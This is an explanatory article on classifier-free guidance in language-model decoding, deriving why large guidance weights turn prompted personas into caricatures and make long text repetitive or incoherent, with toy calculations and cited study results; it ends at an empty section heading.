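# Exaggeration and text degeneration under large guidance weights in language model decoding

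## What does a guidance weight do when a language model writes?

Classifier-free guidance steers a generative model while it produces output. In a language model, it compares the predictions for the next word under two different prompts and amplifies the difference between them. The guidance weight is a number that sets how much to amplify that difference. Modest weights tend to make a model follow its prompt more closely. Large weights can make a cheerful persona manic and cause long passages to repeat themselves or become incoherent. At large weights, steering away from a trait can also produce its opposite.

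### From logits to words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hugging Face's documentation page *Text generation* describes how the model takes the initial text (the prompt) and whatever it has generated so far, produces the next token, and repeats until it reaches a set length or an end-of-sequence token.

On each pass the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

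P(token) = exp(logit of the token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three candidate tokens become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, because a constant added to all of them cancels in the division.

The software then chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the 9% token comes up about one time in eleven. The software can also divide every logit by a temperature before applying the softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even but doesn't change their order. At a temperature of 0.5 the three tokens above get roughly 87%, 12% and 2%, and at a temperature of 2 they get roughly 51%, 31% and 19%.

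A prompt gives the model more text to condition on, which can shift every one of these probabilities. In *Context Steering*, a study of personalised answers, He, Pandey and colleagues (2024) put "I am a toddler" before a request to explain Newton's second law. The model then explained the law in terms of pushing a toy car instead of formulas and proportionality.

### The guided rule

Guidance needs two prompts. The target prompt, c, is the one whose effect the user wants to strengthen. The contrast prompt, c̄, is the one to steer away from, and it may be empty, a default instruction, or a description of an unwanted persona. The model runs once under each prompt, on the same text so far, and the software combines the two results:

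guided score(token) = log P(token | c̄) + γ [log P(token | c) − log P(token | c̄)]

A softmax over these scores gives the distribution for the next token. The guidance weight is γ. The bracketed term is the log ratio, which measures the evidence that a token gives for the target prompt over the contrast prompt. It is positive for tokens that are more likely under the target prompt, negative for tokens that are less likely, and zero for a token, such as a comma, that is equally likely under both.

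When γ is 0, the bracket drops out and the model writes as it would under the contrast prompt. When γ is 1, the two contrast terms cancel, which leaves ordinary prompting with c. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two. Weights above 1 extrapolate along the line from the contrast prompt to the target prompt and past the target, giving distributions that neither prompt produces by itself. Negative weights extrapolate in the opposite direction, past the contrast prompt. Swapping the two prompts turns a weight of γ into 1 − γ, so a weight of −2 on the toddler context is the same as a weight of 3 with the toddler context as the contrast.

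A toy case with invented numbers makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the target prompt calls for cheerfulness and only three opening words are possible.

| Opening word | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 90% | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| "Great" | 9% | 40% | 58% | 44% | 26% |
| "Yay" | 1% | 10% | 33% | 55% | 74% |

"Yay" is the least likely opening under both prompts, but it becomes the most likely at a weight of 3. This happens because the cheerful prompt makes "Yay" ten times more likely and "Great" only about 4.4 times more likely. Changing the temperature of either distribution could not make "Yay" the most likely opening.

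The Llama 2 7B chat outputs reported by He and colleagues show the same shift in real text. At a weight of −2, the answer to a user who claims to be a toddler opens with the law's formal name, like an encyclopedia entry. At 0, it is an ordinary helpful reply. At 4, it begins with "WOWZA!", includes giggling, and calls the reader "you little TODDLER".

### Why "classifier-free"

Classifier-free guidance is named in contrast to the method it replaced, which used a classifier to guide diffusion models. These models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) steered that process with a second network, an image classifier. At each step, the classifier computed how to change the half-finished image to make it look more like the wanted class. Increasing the classifier's influence made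 the images more faithful but less varied.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) removes the need for a classifier. The classifier had to be trained on noisy images, which generally ruled out using an off-the-shelf one. Ho and Salimans also worried that, because stepping along a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on an image classifier, guided images might score well on classifier-based quality measures partly by fooling the classifier. Their method, first presented at a workshop in 2021, uses a single network for both predictions. During training, they randomly drop the class label some of the time, so the network learns to work with and without it. During generation, they combine its two predictions as the guided rule does.

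Bayes' rule connects the two methods. Let x be a whole text (or image), P(x) its probability with no prompt, and P(c | x) a classifier's probability that x belongs with the prompt c. Classifier guidance aims at a distribution that counts the classifier's verdict γ times over:

guided P(x) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)^γ

By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) = P(x | c) · P(c) / P(x). The factor P(c) is the same for every x, so it disappears into the constant of proportionality:

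guided P(x) ∝ P(x) · [P(x | c) / P(x)]^γ

Taking logarithms gives log P(x) + γ [log P(x | c) − log P(x)], plus a constant, which is the guided rule with an empty contrast prompt. The ratio between two of the generative model's own predictions, P(x | c) / P(x), acts as a classifier, which Ho and Salimans call an implicit classifier. Replacing P(x) with P(x | c̄) gives the general version, the tilted distribution.

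Applying the guidance rule token by token generally only approximates the tilted distribution over whole texts. The log ratios add up along a text, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, but each step ends in a softmax, which divides by a total that depends on the text so far. This total is always one at weights of 0 and 1, where the match is exact, but at other weights it varies from one partial text to the next. In particular, the token-by-token procedure scores each token on the evidence that the token itself carries, without accounting for how it affects the text that follows.

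Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in *What does guidance do?* that guided diffusion models do not sample from the tilted distribution either, because tilting a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then tilting. Bayes' rule therefore explains which distribution guidance is meant to sample from, but not what it produces in text or images.

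### What the ratio measures

The implicit classifier answers a different question depending on the contrast prompt. With an empty one,

P(x | c) / P(x) = P(c | x) / P(c)

so the ratio stands for the probability that the text goes with c, up to a constant. With a second prompt,

P(x | c) / P(x | c̄) = [P(c | x) / P(c̄ | x)] · [P(c̄) / P(c)]

and the ratio stands, again up to a constant, for the odds between the two prompts. Everything else that the text might have been a response to drops out of the comparison.

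Odds can keep growing without limit as a probability approaches one. Suppose c and c̄ are the only candidates and a change of wording raises the probability of c from 99% to 99.9%. The probability grows by a factor of 1.01 and the odds by a factor of about 10. A weight of 3 cubes these factors, to 1.03 and roughly 1,000. In principle, a second prompt therefore gives large weights much more room to keep pushing a text that already fits the target well. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Any particular prompt has a tiny prior probability, so without a second prompt its probability can still rise by a large factor before reaching one. A model's predictions without a prompt are also not a true average over all prompts.

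A more practical reason to use a second prompt is that contrasting with an empty context amplifies too much. He and colleagues note that the context "I am of low STEM proficiency" also signals that science is the subject, so the rule raises the probability of all talk about science. Contrasting it with "I am of high STEM proficiency" leaves only the difference in proficiency. In *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026) apply a similar contrast to correctness. They compare a model's predictions for a question with its predictions for the same question plus an instruction to answer wrongly, and interpret the ratio as the odds that an answer is correct. They use these odds to weight tokens during training rather than to guide the model's output, but the Bayesian interpretation is the same.

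Ho and Salimans gave two reasons for caution about the implicit classifier. They cite earlier work in which purpose-built classifiers generally beat those derived from generative models, and they note that the difference between two diffusion predictions need not correspond to any classifier. The second concern doesn't apply to language models, which assign every text a probability under each prompt, so the ratio of those probabilities always exists. The first concern still applies, because the ratio may be reliable for ordinary text but not for strange text, and a large weight magnifies its errors along with everything else.

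### Guidance without retraining

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to language models as a general-purpose tool, after others had tried variants for narrower purposes such as reducing toxicity. A language model can predict the next token without the prompt and needs no extra training to do so, because it has learned from finite stretches of text that start anywhere. An image diffusion model has to be trained with some labels dropped before it can make predictions without one.

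In the conference version of the work, Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues (2024) gave a model the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", contrasted it with an empty prompt, and ranked the vocabulary by log ratio at each step. Words about dragons, flight and city landmarks ranked highest, while "Queensland", "hostages" and "1913" ranked lowest. The researchers also measured the spread of the next-token distribution in Falcon-7b-Base, a model without instruction training, on about 33,000 sample texts, and found that guidance cut the mean entropy from 5.4 to 4.7. Guidance also reordered the leading tokens, which lowering the temperature would not do. For most prompts, the best weights they found were below 2, whereas image generators commonly use 3 to 5.

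For chatbots, Sanchez and colleagues used the default system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) as the contrast. The default prompt ended with a request for "an appropriate response" and the target prompt with a request for "a sad response", so guidance had little to amplify besides the sadness. Another reason to avoid an empty contrast in chat models is that instruction-tuned models, as Li and colleagues observe, always expect a prompt, so deleting it puts the model in a situation that its later training never covered. The claim that guidance needs "no special training" is therefore most clearly true of base models, and it is true of chat models as long as the contrast is a sensible prompt in its own right.

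Guidance requires running the model twice for every token, which doubles the computation, and keeping two sets of intermediate results in memory.

### Other symbols for the same weight

Papers count the weight from different starting points. Sanchez and colleagues start from the contrast prompt, as the guided rule above does. Many others start from the target prompt and count only the guidance added beyond it, so their weight is one lower for the same output. *Progress by Pieces* (2025), a paper on models that generate images token by token, uses the second convention.

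| Work | Symbol | Contrast prompt alone | Target prompt alone | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez and colleagues | γ | 0 | 1 | none needed |
| Ho and Salimans | w | −1 | 0 | γ = w + 1 |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | w | −1 | 0 | γ = w + 1 |
| He and colleagues | λ | −1 | 0 | γ = λ + 1 |
| Li and colleagues | λ | −1 | 0 | γ = λ + 1 |
| *Progress by Pieces* | s | −1 | 0 | γ = s + 1 |

*Context Steering* gives two inconsistent formulas for the effect of λ. Its decoding equation multiplies the predictions with context by 1 + λ and those without by −λ, which implies a probability ratio raised to the power 1 + λ. Its probabilistic formula raises that ratio to the power λ instead. At λ = 0, the decoding equation gives the model with the context, while the probabilistic formula gives the model without it. He and colleagues generated their text with the decoding equation, so the conversion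 in the table follows from it.

Contrastive decoding, a related method, does not fit the table. It subtracts the logits of a weaker model from those of a stronger one, and the coefficients need not sum to one as they do in the guided rule. With a coefficient of a on the stronger model and −b on the weaker, where a is larger than b, the result equals guidance at γ = a / (a − b) with a temperature of 1 / (a − b). When a and b are equal, no finite γ corresponds to it, and the score depends only on the log ratio between the two models, not on how likely a token is overall. Contrastive decoding weights are therefore not directly comparable with γ.

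### How widely people use it

Li and colleagues describe classifier-free guidance as a standard component of modern text-to-image systems. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* that it is also widely used in image generators that, like language models, work token by token.

Sanchez and colleagues reported in 2024 that two leading open-source packages for language models, Hugging Face's library and llama.cpp, had built guidance in. But a change to llama.cpp's code titled *llama : refactor sampling v2 (#9294)* removed the command-line options for setting a contrast prompt and a guidance weight. In May 2026 Li and colleagues wrote that guidance was "not widely adopted" in running large language models, and that the usual procedure for models that read both images and text leaves it out because it does not reliably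 help. Diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right, gained guidance methods only recently, and *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) found very few.

The rule also needs token probabilities at every step, which limits it to models that people run themselves and, as He and colleagues note, hosted models that return log probabilities. Much of the experimental work therefore uses small open models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026. A weight that suits one of them may not suit a current model.

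## Why does a weight above one turn a trait into a caricature?

"Yay" overtook more likely openings in the toy example because guidance favours a word according to how much more likely the target prompt makes it, even if the word remains rare. The words that gain most tend to be the most obvious signs of a trait. With a large weight, the model uses them everywhere instead of now and then, as a speaker with the trait would.

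### Four tokens at rising weights

Suppose the target prompt asks for enthusiasm, the contrast prompt is neutral, and the model is about to generate its next word. The numbers in this example are invented, with the rest of the vocabulary combined into a single token, "other".

| Token | γ = 0 (c̄) | γ = 1 (c) | Ratio | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 60% | 60% | 1 | 47% | 24% | 0.6% |
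| "delighted" | 10% | 30% | 3 | 41% | 36% | 2.6% |
| "WOWZA" | 0.01% | 1% | 100 | 8% | 40% | 97% |
| other | 29.99% | 9% | 0.3 | 4% | 1% | 0.01% |

The ratio is P(w | c) / P(w | c̄). A token's guided probability is its probability under c̄ times its ratio raised to the power γ, divided by the sum of these products for all four tokens. At γ = 2 the products are 0.60, 0.90, 1.00 and 0.03, so the guided probability of "WOWZA" is 1.00/2.53, or about 40%. At γ = 3 it is 100/103.3, or 97%.

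"WOWZA" becomes more likely than "good" near γ = 1.9, where 0.0001 × 100^γ equals 0.60, and more likely than "delighted" shortly before γ = 2. Its probability is only 1% under the enthusiastic prompt alone, but it rises abruptly from 8% at γ = 1.5 to 82% at γ = 2.5.

### Why a low temperature does something else

For any two tokens a and b, the guided rule implies

guided odds of a over b = [P(a | c̄) / P(b | c̄)] × [ratio of a / ratio of b]^γ

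The first factor doesn't depend on γ, but if a has the higher ratio, the second grows without limit as γ increases. A large enough weight therefore makes a more likely than b, however rare a was at the start. Across the whole vocabulary, probability moves towards the token with the highest ratio.

Lowering the temperature also concentrates probability, but on the token most likely under the target prompt c. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability under c before rescaling, which raises "good" from 60% to 79% and lowers "WOWZA" to 0.02%. Guidance at γ = 2 instead lowers "good" to 24% and raises "WOWZA" to 40%. The two methods agree only when every token has the same probability under the contrast prompt, because the ratio is then proportional to P(w | c).

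The tokens with the highest ratios must be rare under the contrast prompt. No probability exceeds one, so a token's ratio can't exceed 1 / P(w | c̄). A word with a 60% chance under the contrast prompt can't have a ratio above 1.67, and only words with a chance of 1% or less can reach 100. At very large weights, guidance therefore chooses among words that are very unlikely under the neutral contrast prompt and may be very unlikely under the target prompt too. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), which studies guidance for system prompts, recommends avoiding tokens that are very unlikely under the target prompt, even when the implicit classifier rates them highly.

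### How the evidence grows with the weight

A short derivation shows that this is a general pattern. Write ℓ(w) for a token's log ratio and m for the average of ℓ over the guided distribution at weight γ. Differentiating the guided probability with respect to γ gives

rate of change of P(w) = P(w) × [ℓ(w) − m]

A token gains probability while its log ratio is above the current average and loses probability once the average has passed it. Multiplying both sides by ℓ(w) and adding up over the vocabulary gives

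rate of change of m = average of ℓ² − m² = variance of ℓ

A variance can't be negative, so for a given preceding text, the average log ratio never falls as the weight rises. It stays constant only if every available token has the same ratio. In the four-token example (using natural logarithms), the average is 0.27 at γ = 1, 2.20 at γ = 2 and 4.49 at γ = 3, close to the log ratio of "WOWZA" itself, 4.61. The variance is about 0.6 at γ = 1 and 4 at γ = 2, so the same small increase in the weight raises the average much more at γ = 2 than at γ = 1.

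The value at γ = 1 is the average amount of evidence carried by the target prompt's own next word. Above one, the average is higher. In that sense, guided text is more typical of the prompt than anything the prompt would normally produce, which is close to a definition of caricature. In this example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 instead reduces the average from 0.27 to 0.20, because it makes "good" more likely and "good" carries no evidence of enthusiasm.

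A user asking for enthusiasm probably had "delighted" in mind. Its probability peaks at 42% near γ = 1.7, where the average log ratio reaches the word's own value of 1.10, and then declines. As γ increases, every token except the one with the highest log ratio eventually becomes less likely, even if it expresses the trait well.

Entropy, which measures the spread of the distribution, can rise or fall as the guidance weight γ increases. Its rate of change is minus the covariance between a token's log probability and its log ratio. Entropy therefore falls when guidance favours tokens that are already likely, and it can rise while guidance is bringing rare tokens closer in probability to common ones. In the example, it rises from 1.34 bits at γ = 1 to 1.62 bits at γ = 2, when three tokens have sizeable shares of the probability, and then falls to 0.23 bits at γ = 3.

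Sanchez and colleagues measured a fall in mean entropy in Falcon-7b-Base, but this is an average over many steps, and entropy may have risen at some of them. They also listed the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability at each step. Guidance shortened this list, and the guided list shared only about half its tokens with the list from ordinary prompting. A lower temperature would also shorten the list, so the overlap alone doesn't show how much of the effect resembles that of temperature. The reordering of the leading tokens is better evidence that guidance and temperature have different effects.

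### Why nothing tells the rule to stop

A true classifier would limit the exaggeration. Suppose the next word is equally likely to have come from either of the two prompts, and a classifier gives the probability that it came from the enthusiastic one. That probability is 50% for "good", 75% for "delighted" and 99% for "WOWZA". Classifier guidance multiplies each token's overall probability (here the average of its probabilities under the two prompts) by the classifier's probability raised to the power γ.

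At γ = 1 this gives exactly the target prompt's distribution, as the guided rule does. At γ = 3 the results are very different:

| Token | True classifier, γ = 3 | Odds between the prompts, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 45% | 0.6% |
| "delighted" | 51% | 2.6% |
| "WOWZA" | 3% | 97% |
| other | 1% | 0.01% |

With the true classifier, "WOWZA" would not become the most likely token until a weight of about 13, because the classifier's probabilities for "WOWZA" and "delighted" differ by a factor of only 1.32. The corresponding odds, 100 and 3, differ by a factor of 33.

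This also helps explain why a caricature has markers in every sentence, not just the first. Suppose a second "WOWZA" carried the same ratio as the first. The classifier's probability could hardly rise any further, but the odds would grow another hundredfold, which a weight of 3 turns into a factor of a million. In practice the second ratio may well be smaller, since exuberance is more probable under either prompt after one "WOWZA", but the odds can still keep growing with each new marker.

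### The toddler and the dragon

The answers to "I am a toddler" that He and colleagues collected from Llama 2 7B chat show the same progression. With ordinary prompting (γ = 1), the speaker is already playing a part, adjusting imaginary glasses, addressing a "little buddy", and calling Newton's second law "a super cool secret code". At γ = 2, the speaker says "WOWZA!", giggles, and, in a stage direction, bounces the reader up and down. At γ = 4, the speaker has the reader on one knee, chases a toy, and shouts single words in capitals.

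The answers contain less physics as γ increases. At γ = 1, the example is a push that makes a toy car move. At γ = 2, it is pushing hard with your feet to go faster, and at γ = 4 the law "is like when you run around and play". These are shortened excerpts from individual answers, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

The effect was milder when the user claimed a D- in elementary school science. At γ = 4, the answer had more sympathy and more emojis, but it still placed Newton in the 17th century and began to state the law. The same weight may have done less here because consoling someone about a bad grade has less of a stock register than talking to toddlers, which has very distinctive words, though two examples aren't enough to establish this.

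Guidance amplifies whatever the model associates with a prompt, including things the user never mentioned. He et al. gave the same model the context "I am a black person interested in science". At γ = 1, the output was an ordinary explanation of the law. At γ = 4, the explanation used the example of a police officer trying to stop the reader in the street, and calculated that the officer would need a force of 350 newtons. The matching answer for a white reader contained a toy car and a short lecture on racial identity. This can happen because an association too weak to appear in normal use can still have a high ratio.

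Sanchez and colleagues ranked the tokens at each step for a prompt about a dragon over Paris, and their rankings show what a model would write if it chose tokens by the ratio alone. Some form of the word "dragon" ranks first at six of the 28 steps they display. The guided model's actual continuation had the dragon landing on Notre Dame Cathedral, circling Paris a bit, and flying over the Eiffel Tower. Only three of the tokens it wrote, "landing", "Cathedral" and "circled", were among the five highest-ranked at their step. The contrast model's own probabilities still had enough influence to keep the sentence grammatical.

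Without that influence, the text would be strange as well as obsessive. After "Notre", the top-ranked token is "Basil", and "Dame" is not in the top five, presumably because "Dame" is almost certain to follow "Notre" whether or not a prompt mentions Paris. After "flew", the top-ranked token is "ukong", a fragment of a word. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the highest ratio can easily belong to a token whose tiny probabilities the model has estimated badly.

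### Obvious blindness

In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (2024), Chang, Peng and colleagues found a factual version of the "Notre Dame" problem in contrastive decoding, which compares a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" one. They divide the amateur's logits by a temperature T and subtract the result from the expert's logits. Apart from a change in overall temperature, this matches guidance at γ = T / (T − 1), so T = 2 corresponds to γ = 2.

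They interpret the subtraction as a forecast of the logits of a much larger, hypothetical model. The forecast would be exact if every logit changed linearly with the logarithm of model size, and it becomes less accurate as the logits depart from that pattern. With the 6.9-billion-parameter and 70-million-parameter Pythia models they used, a T of 2 would imply a model of about 680 billion parameters, and a T of 1.5 one of about 67 trillion.

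Chang and colleagues give an example where subtracting the amateur's logits fails. A simple question contains clues that point to flying animals, and the obvious answer is "Bees". Both models give "Bees" a high probability. The expert also gives some probability to "Invertebrates", but the amateur gives that rarer word a very low logit. The subtraction therefore penalises "Bees" heavily and "Invertebrates" hardly at all, so "Invertebrates" gets the highest score, even though it is a worse answer because many invertebrates can't fly. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness", and they propose a decoding method that fits curves to probabilities to avoid it.

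"Good" is the obvious answer in the four-token example. It has a 60% chance under both prompts, so its ratio is 1, and a weight of 3 nearly eliminates it. In a full reply, a persona's markers can similarly crowd out the content that the two prompts have in common. Newton's second law is the right topic whether or not the reader is a toddler, so the log ratio adds a lot to the score of every giggle but little or nothing to much of the physics.

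### Measuring caricature

The most developed measure of caricature comes from research on simulating people with ordinary prompts. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) starts from the psychologist David Perkins's definition of a caricature, which exaggerates the features that set its subject apart. A caricature must therefore individuate as well as exaggerate, meaning that an observer can still tell whom it depicts. By this standard the "WOWZA" answers are caricatures, but strings of word fragments are not, because they distort everything and leave the subject unrecognisable.

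To test individuation, Cheng and colleagues generate 100 answers from a persona and 100 from an unspecified "person" on the same topic, and train a classifier to tell them apart. To measure exaggeration, they collect two further kinds of reference text: the persona speaking on no particular topic, and the unspecified person speaking on the topic. They find the words that most distinguish the two, use them to draw an axis from topic to persona, and locate the simulated answer along it:

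exaggeration = (answer − topic text) / (persona text − topic text)

Each term is an average similarity to the axis. A score of 0 means that the answer is as similar to the axis as an unspecified person's answer would be, and a score of 1 means that it reads like the persona talking only about itself. The distinguishing words are chosen by weighted log-odds, which is closely related to the log ratio, so guidance directly increases the kind of difference that the measure detects. Because ordinary prompting sets both ends of the scale, the formula allows a heavily guided answer to score above 1.

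GPT-4 produced caricatures even without guidance. When it posted about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote about identity and activism, but as an unspecified person it stayed on the subject. Across 15 personas in a simulated online forum, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative ones, and higher for broad topics such as health than for specific questions. The measure can miss caricature, since simulated women scored low even though the model had them enthusing about vacuum cleaners. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with many agents, reuses both scores with GPT-3.5, again with prompting only.

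These scores compare a model with itself, so they don't show whether real people are equally distinctive. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to answer survey questions as people with given demographics, then measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains among real and simulated respondents. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among simulated ones. The models exaggerated group differences for nearly every combination of question and group, both in a US survey and in one covering 63 countries. The larger models did so at least as much as the smallest.

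Other work reaches similar conclusions with different methods. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) counts the words that distinguish a group's self-descriptions and measures how varied the descriptions are. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well a classifier can identify a social group from free associations. When GPT-4o mini predicted how members of each group would respond, the classifier was right up to 99.9% of the time, far more often than with human predictions. When the model answered in character instead, accuracy was near chance in most domains, so the result depends heavily on how the researcher poses the task.

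### What studies of guided personas leave out

Little work from 2025 or 2026 measures caricature under guided decoding. Studies of guided personas usually score how strongly a trait comes through and treat more as better. *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) steers role-playing models with log ratios computed with and without each persona attribute, and rates personality traits from 1 to 5. A caricature would score 5 on this scale, barely above the 4.98 for conscientiousness that Qwen2.5-7B reached with a detailed persona prompt and no guidance. The volunteers in the study by He and colleagues also judged how personalised an answer was, not whether it was overdone.

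Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, contrast personas with the default assistant prompt. When Qwen-2.5-14B played a student who is weak at maths, it answered 91% of grade-school word problems correctly at γ = 1, 31.5% at γ = 2 and 11% at γ = 3. Dong and colleagues count this as success, but they set no target for how many problems a weak student should solve, so 11% could be accurate or exaggerated. Accuracy for a strong-student persona also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%, which suggests that some of the weak student's decline was general damage.

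Their reading-level test compares the text with a target, and its results are a good reason not to equate every weight above one with caricature. They asked models to write like people of different ages, and ordinary prompting (γ = 1) produced text that was too advanced. Across five models, the average gap between intended and actual reading level was 1.7 to 3.4 school grades at γ = 1 and 1.4 to 2.5 at γ = 3. Ordinary prompting had expressed the trait too weakly, so extrapolating past the prompt brought the text closer to what the user had asked for, without necessarily exaggerating the people being imitated.

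There is more evidence on activation steering, a related technique that adds a direction to a model's internal activations instead of changing its token scores. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) ranks 53 traits by how much steering strengthens them, and most of the highest-ranked are exaggerated, emotional or attention-grabbing styles. In one model, "hyperbolic" gained the most and "respectful" slightly declined. *SteerX* (2025), a study of personalised writing, found that large steering strengths "over-amplify" a user's preferences. However, it scored texts by their overlap with reference texts, which can't distinguish caricature from other errors.

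*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the rated strength of a trait rises to a peak at low to moderate steering and then declines, while coherence worsens throughout. The same pattern in guided decoding would not contradict the derivation above. The average log ratio at a given step must rise with the weight, but it measures the model's own evidence for a prompt, and a reader may no longer recognise the persona in the text even when that evidence is strong.

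## Why does longer text become repetitive or incoherent?

Heavily guided text can be exaggerated but still readable. As it gets longer, though, it may repeat itself or fill up with words that don't belong. In ordinary sampling, opposite settings cause these two faults. *Mirostat* (2020), a study of how sampling settings affect generated text, found that choosing only among the few most likely tokens makes text increasingly predictable until it repeats excessively, while choosing from a wide range makes it increasingly unpredictable until it becomes incoherent. Guidance can cause both faults at once because it tends to narrow the choice of tokens while moving unlikely ones to the top of the ranking.

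Algebra alone shows that guidance can magnify errors in a model's predictions, and that guiding one token at a time does not sample from the tilted distribution over whole sequences. Experiments show that generated text tends to reinforce its own patterns, but the best evidence for this comes from text generated without guidance.

### Magnified errors

A model's log probabilities are estimates, and they differ somewhat from what a perfectly trained model would predict. Rearranging the guided rule shows what happens to the errors:

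guided score = γ log P(token | c) − (γ − 1) log P(token | c̄)

Suppose the two log probabilities have independent errors with a standard deviation of σ. Then

error of the guided score = σ √(γ² + (γ − 1)²)

The error is σ for ordinary prompting, 2.2σ at γ = 2, 3.6σ at γ = 3 and 6.4σ at γ = 5.

Independence is a pessimistic assumption. The same network makes both predictions from the same text so far, so if it overrates a word under one prompt, it will probably overrate it under the other. With a correlation of ρ between the two errors, the formula becomes

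error of the guided score = σ √(1 + 2(1 − ρ) γ (γ − 1))

If ρ is 1, the errors cancel enough that the guided score is as accurate as ordinary prompting at any weight. If ρ is 0.9, the error is 1.5σ at γ = 3 and 2.2σ at γ = 5. The true value of ρ has to be measured experimentally, and it may well be lower for rare words than for common ones.

Decoding favours the highest scores in a large vocabulary, so it favours overestimates, even though an error is as likely to lower any given token's score as to raise it. Among 50,257 independent, normally distributed errors, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, the largest is typically about 4.24 standard deviations above zero. If σ is 0.5, so that a typical error changes a probability by a factor of about 1.6, the most overrated token gains a factor of roughly 8 at γ = 1, 2,000 at γ = 3 and 800,000 at γ = 5. A correlation of 0.9 between the errors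 in the conditional and unconditional predictions reduces the last two factors to about 23 and 115. Nearly all tokens are out of place at any given point in a sentence, so the most overrated token usually is too. This plausibly explains oddities such as "ukong", which had the highest ratio after "flew" in the dragon example.

The most direct measurement comes from *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies a different kind of language model, one that gradually turns noise into numerical vectors. Each vector should end up close to the vector of a real token. With a constant guidance scale of 2.5, the vectors stayed relatively far from any token until the end. When the scale fell during generation, they finished as close as they did in the baseline. Guidance evidently enlarged the prediction errors, although errors in vectors don't translate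 directly into errors in log probabilities.

For models that write from left to right, the evidence is more circumstantial. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) used two prompts to guide OPT-6.7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter model. The text tended to degenerate once the magnitude of the weight exceeded about 2.5, mostly when they were steering towards a trait. They attribute this to "nonsensical" tokens whose scores rise sharply. That explanation fits the algebra, but they did not test whether the model had assigned those tokens the wrong probabilities or had correctly assigned them tiny ones.

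An example in *Classifier-Free Guidance for LLMs Performance Enhancing* (Roman S, 2024) suggests that errors aren't always necessary. Roman S asked GPT-2 for "extremely polite and friendly" answers to "How are you doing?", with a request for very rude answers as the contrast, and always took the highest-scoring token. At γ = 5 the answer began with "smile". That token ranked around 320th under the polite prompt, with a probability of about 0.04%, compared with 0.0025% under the rude one. The ratio of the two probabilities, 16, was raised to the fifth power, which outweighed the token's rarity. A word with a 10% chance under the rude prompt would have needed a chance of about 30% under the polite one to beat it.

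People associate smiling with politeness, so a ratio of 16 may be quite accurate. "Smile" is a poor first word for the answer because it is rare in that position, just as "WOWZA" was rare in the four-token example. Estimation errors produce more such tokens, and probably account for more of the word fragments than of the recognisable words.

### One token at a time

Sampling one token at a time brings in a different discrepancy, which would remain even if every probability were exact. Sanchez and colleagues derived the guided rule from the tilted distribution by splitting the probability of a whole text into one factor per token. Each factor is only proportional to a guided probability. The missing constant, or normaliser, is the softmax total described earlier:

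Z(text so far) = sum over the vocabulary of P(token | c)^γ × P(token | c̄)^(1 − γ)

Their derivation drops these constants, which is harmless only if they are the same for every possible text.

A two-token text shows the difference. Let γ be 2, and let the first token be A or B, with a 50% chance of each under both prompts. After A, the next token is X with probability 90% or Y with probability 10% under the target prompt, and these probabilities are reversed under the contrast prompt. After B, the two prompts give identical predictions.

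The ratio is 1 whether the first token is A or B, so token-by-token guidance picks A half the time. The tilted distribution also weights each first token by the normaliser for what follows, which is 0.9²/0.1 + 0.1²/0.9, or about 8.11, after A and 1 after B. It therefore gives A a probability of 8.11/9.11, or 89%.

| Text | Ordinary prompting (γ = 1) | Token-by-token guidance (γ = 2) | Tilted distribution (γ = 2) |
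|---|---|---|---|
| A, then X | 45% | 49.9% | 88.9% |
| A, then Y | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B, then anything | 50% | 50% | 11.0% |

In general, for weights above 1, the normaliser is at least 1, and it equals 1 only where the two prompts give the same next-token predictions. The tilted distribution therefore gives extra weight to openings after which the predictions differ.

Diffusion models also fail to sample from the tilted distribution, though for different reasons. In a small example with discrete tokens, *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the sampled distribution differs from the tilted one at every positive guidance strength. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that two standard samplers for image models, given the same guidance, produce distributions that differ from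 each other and from the tilted one.

### Would better sampling cure the exaggeration?

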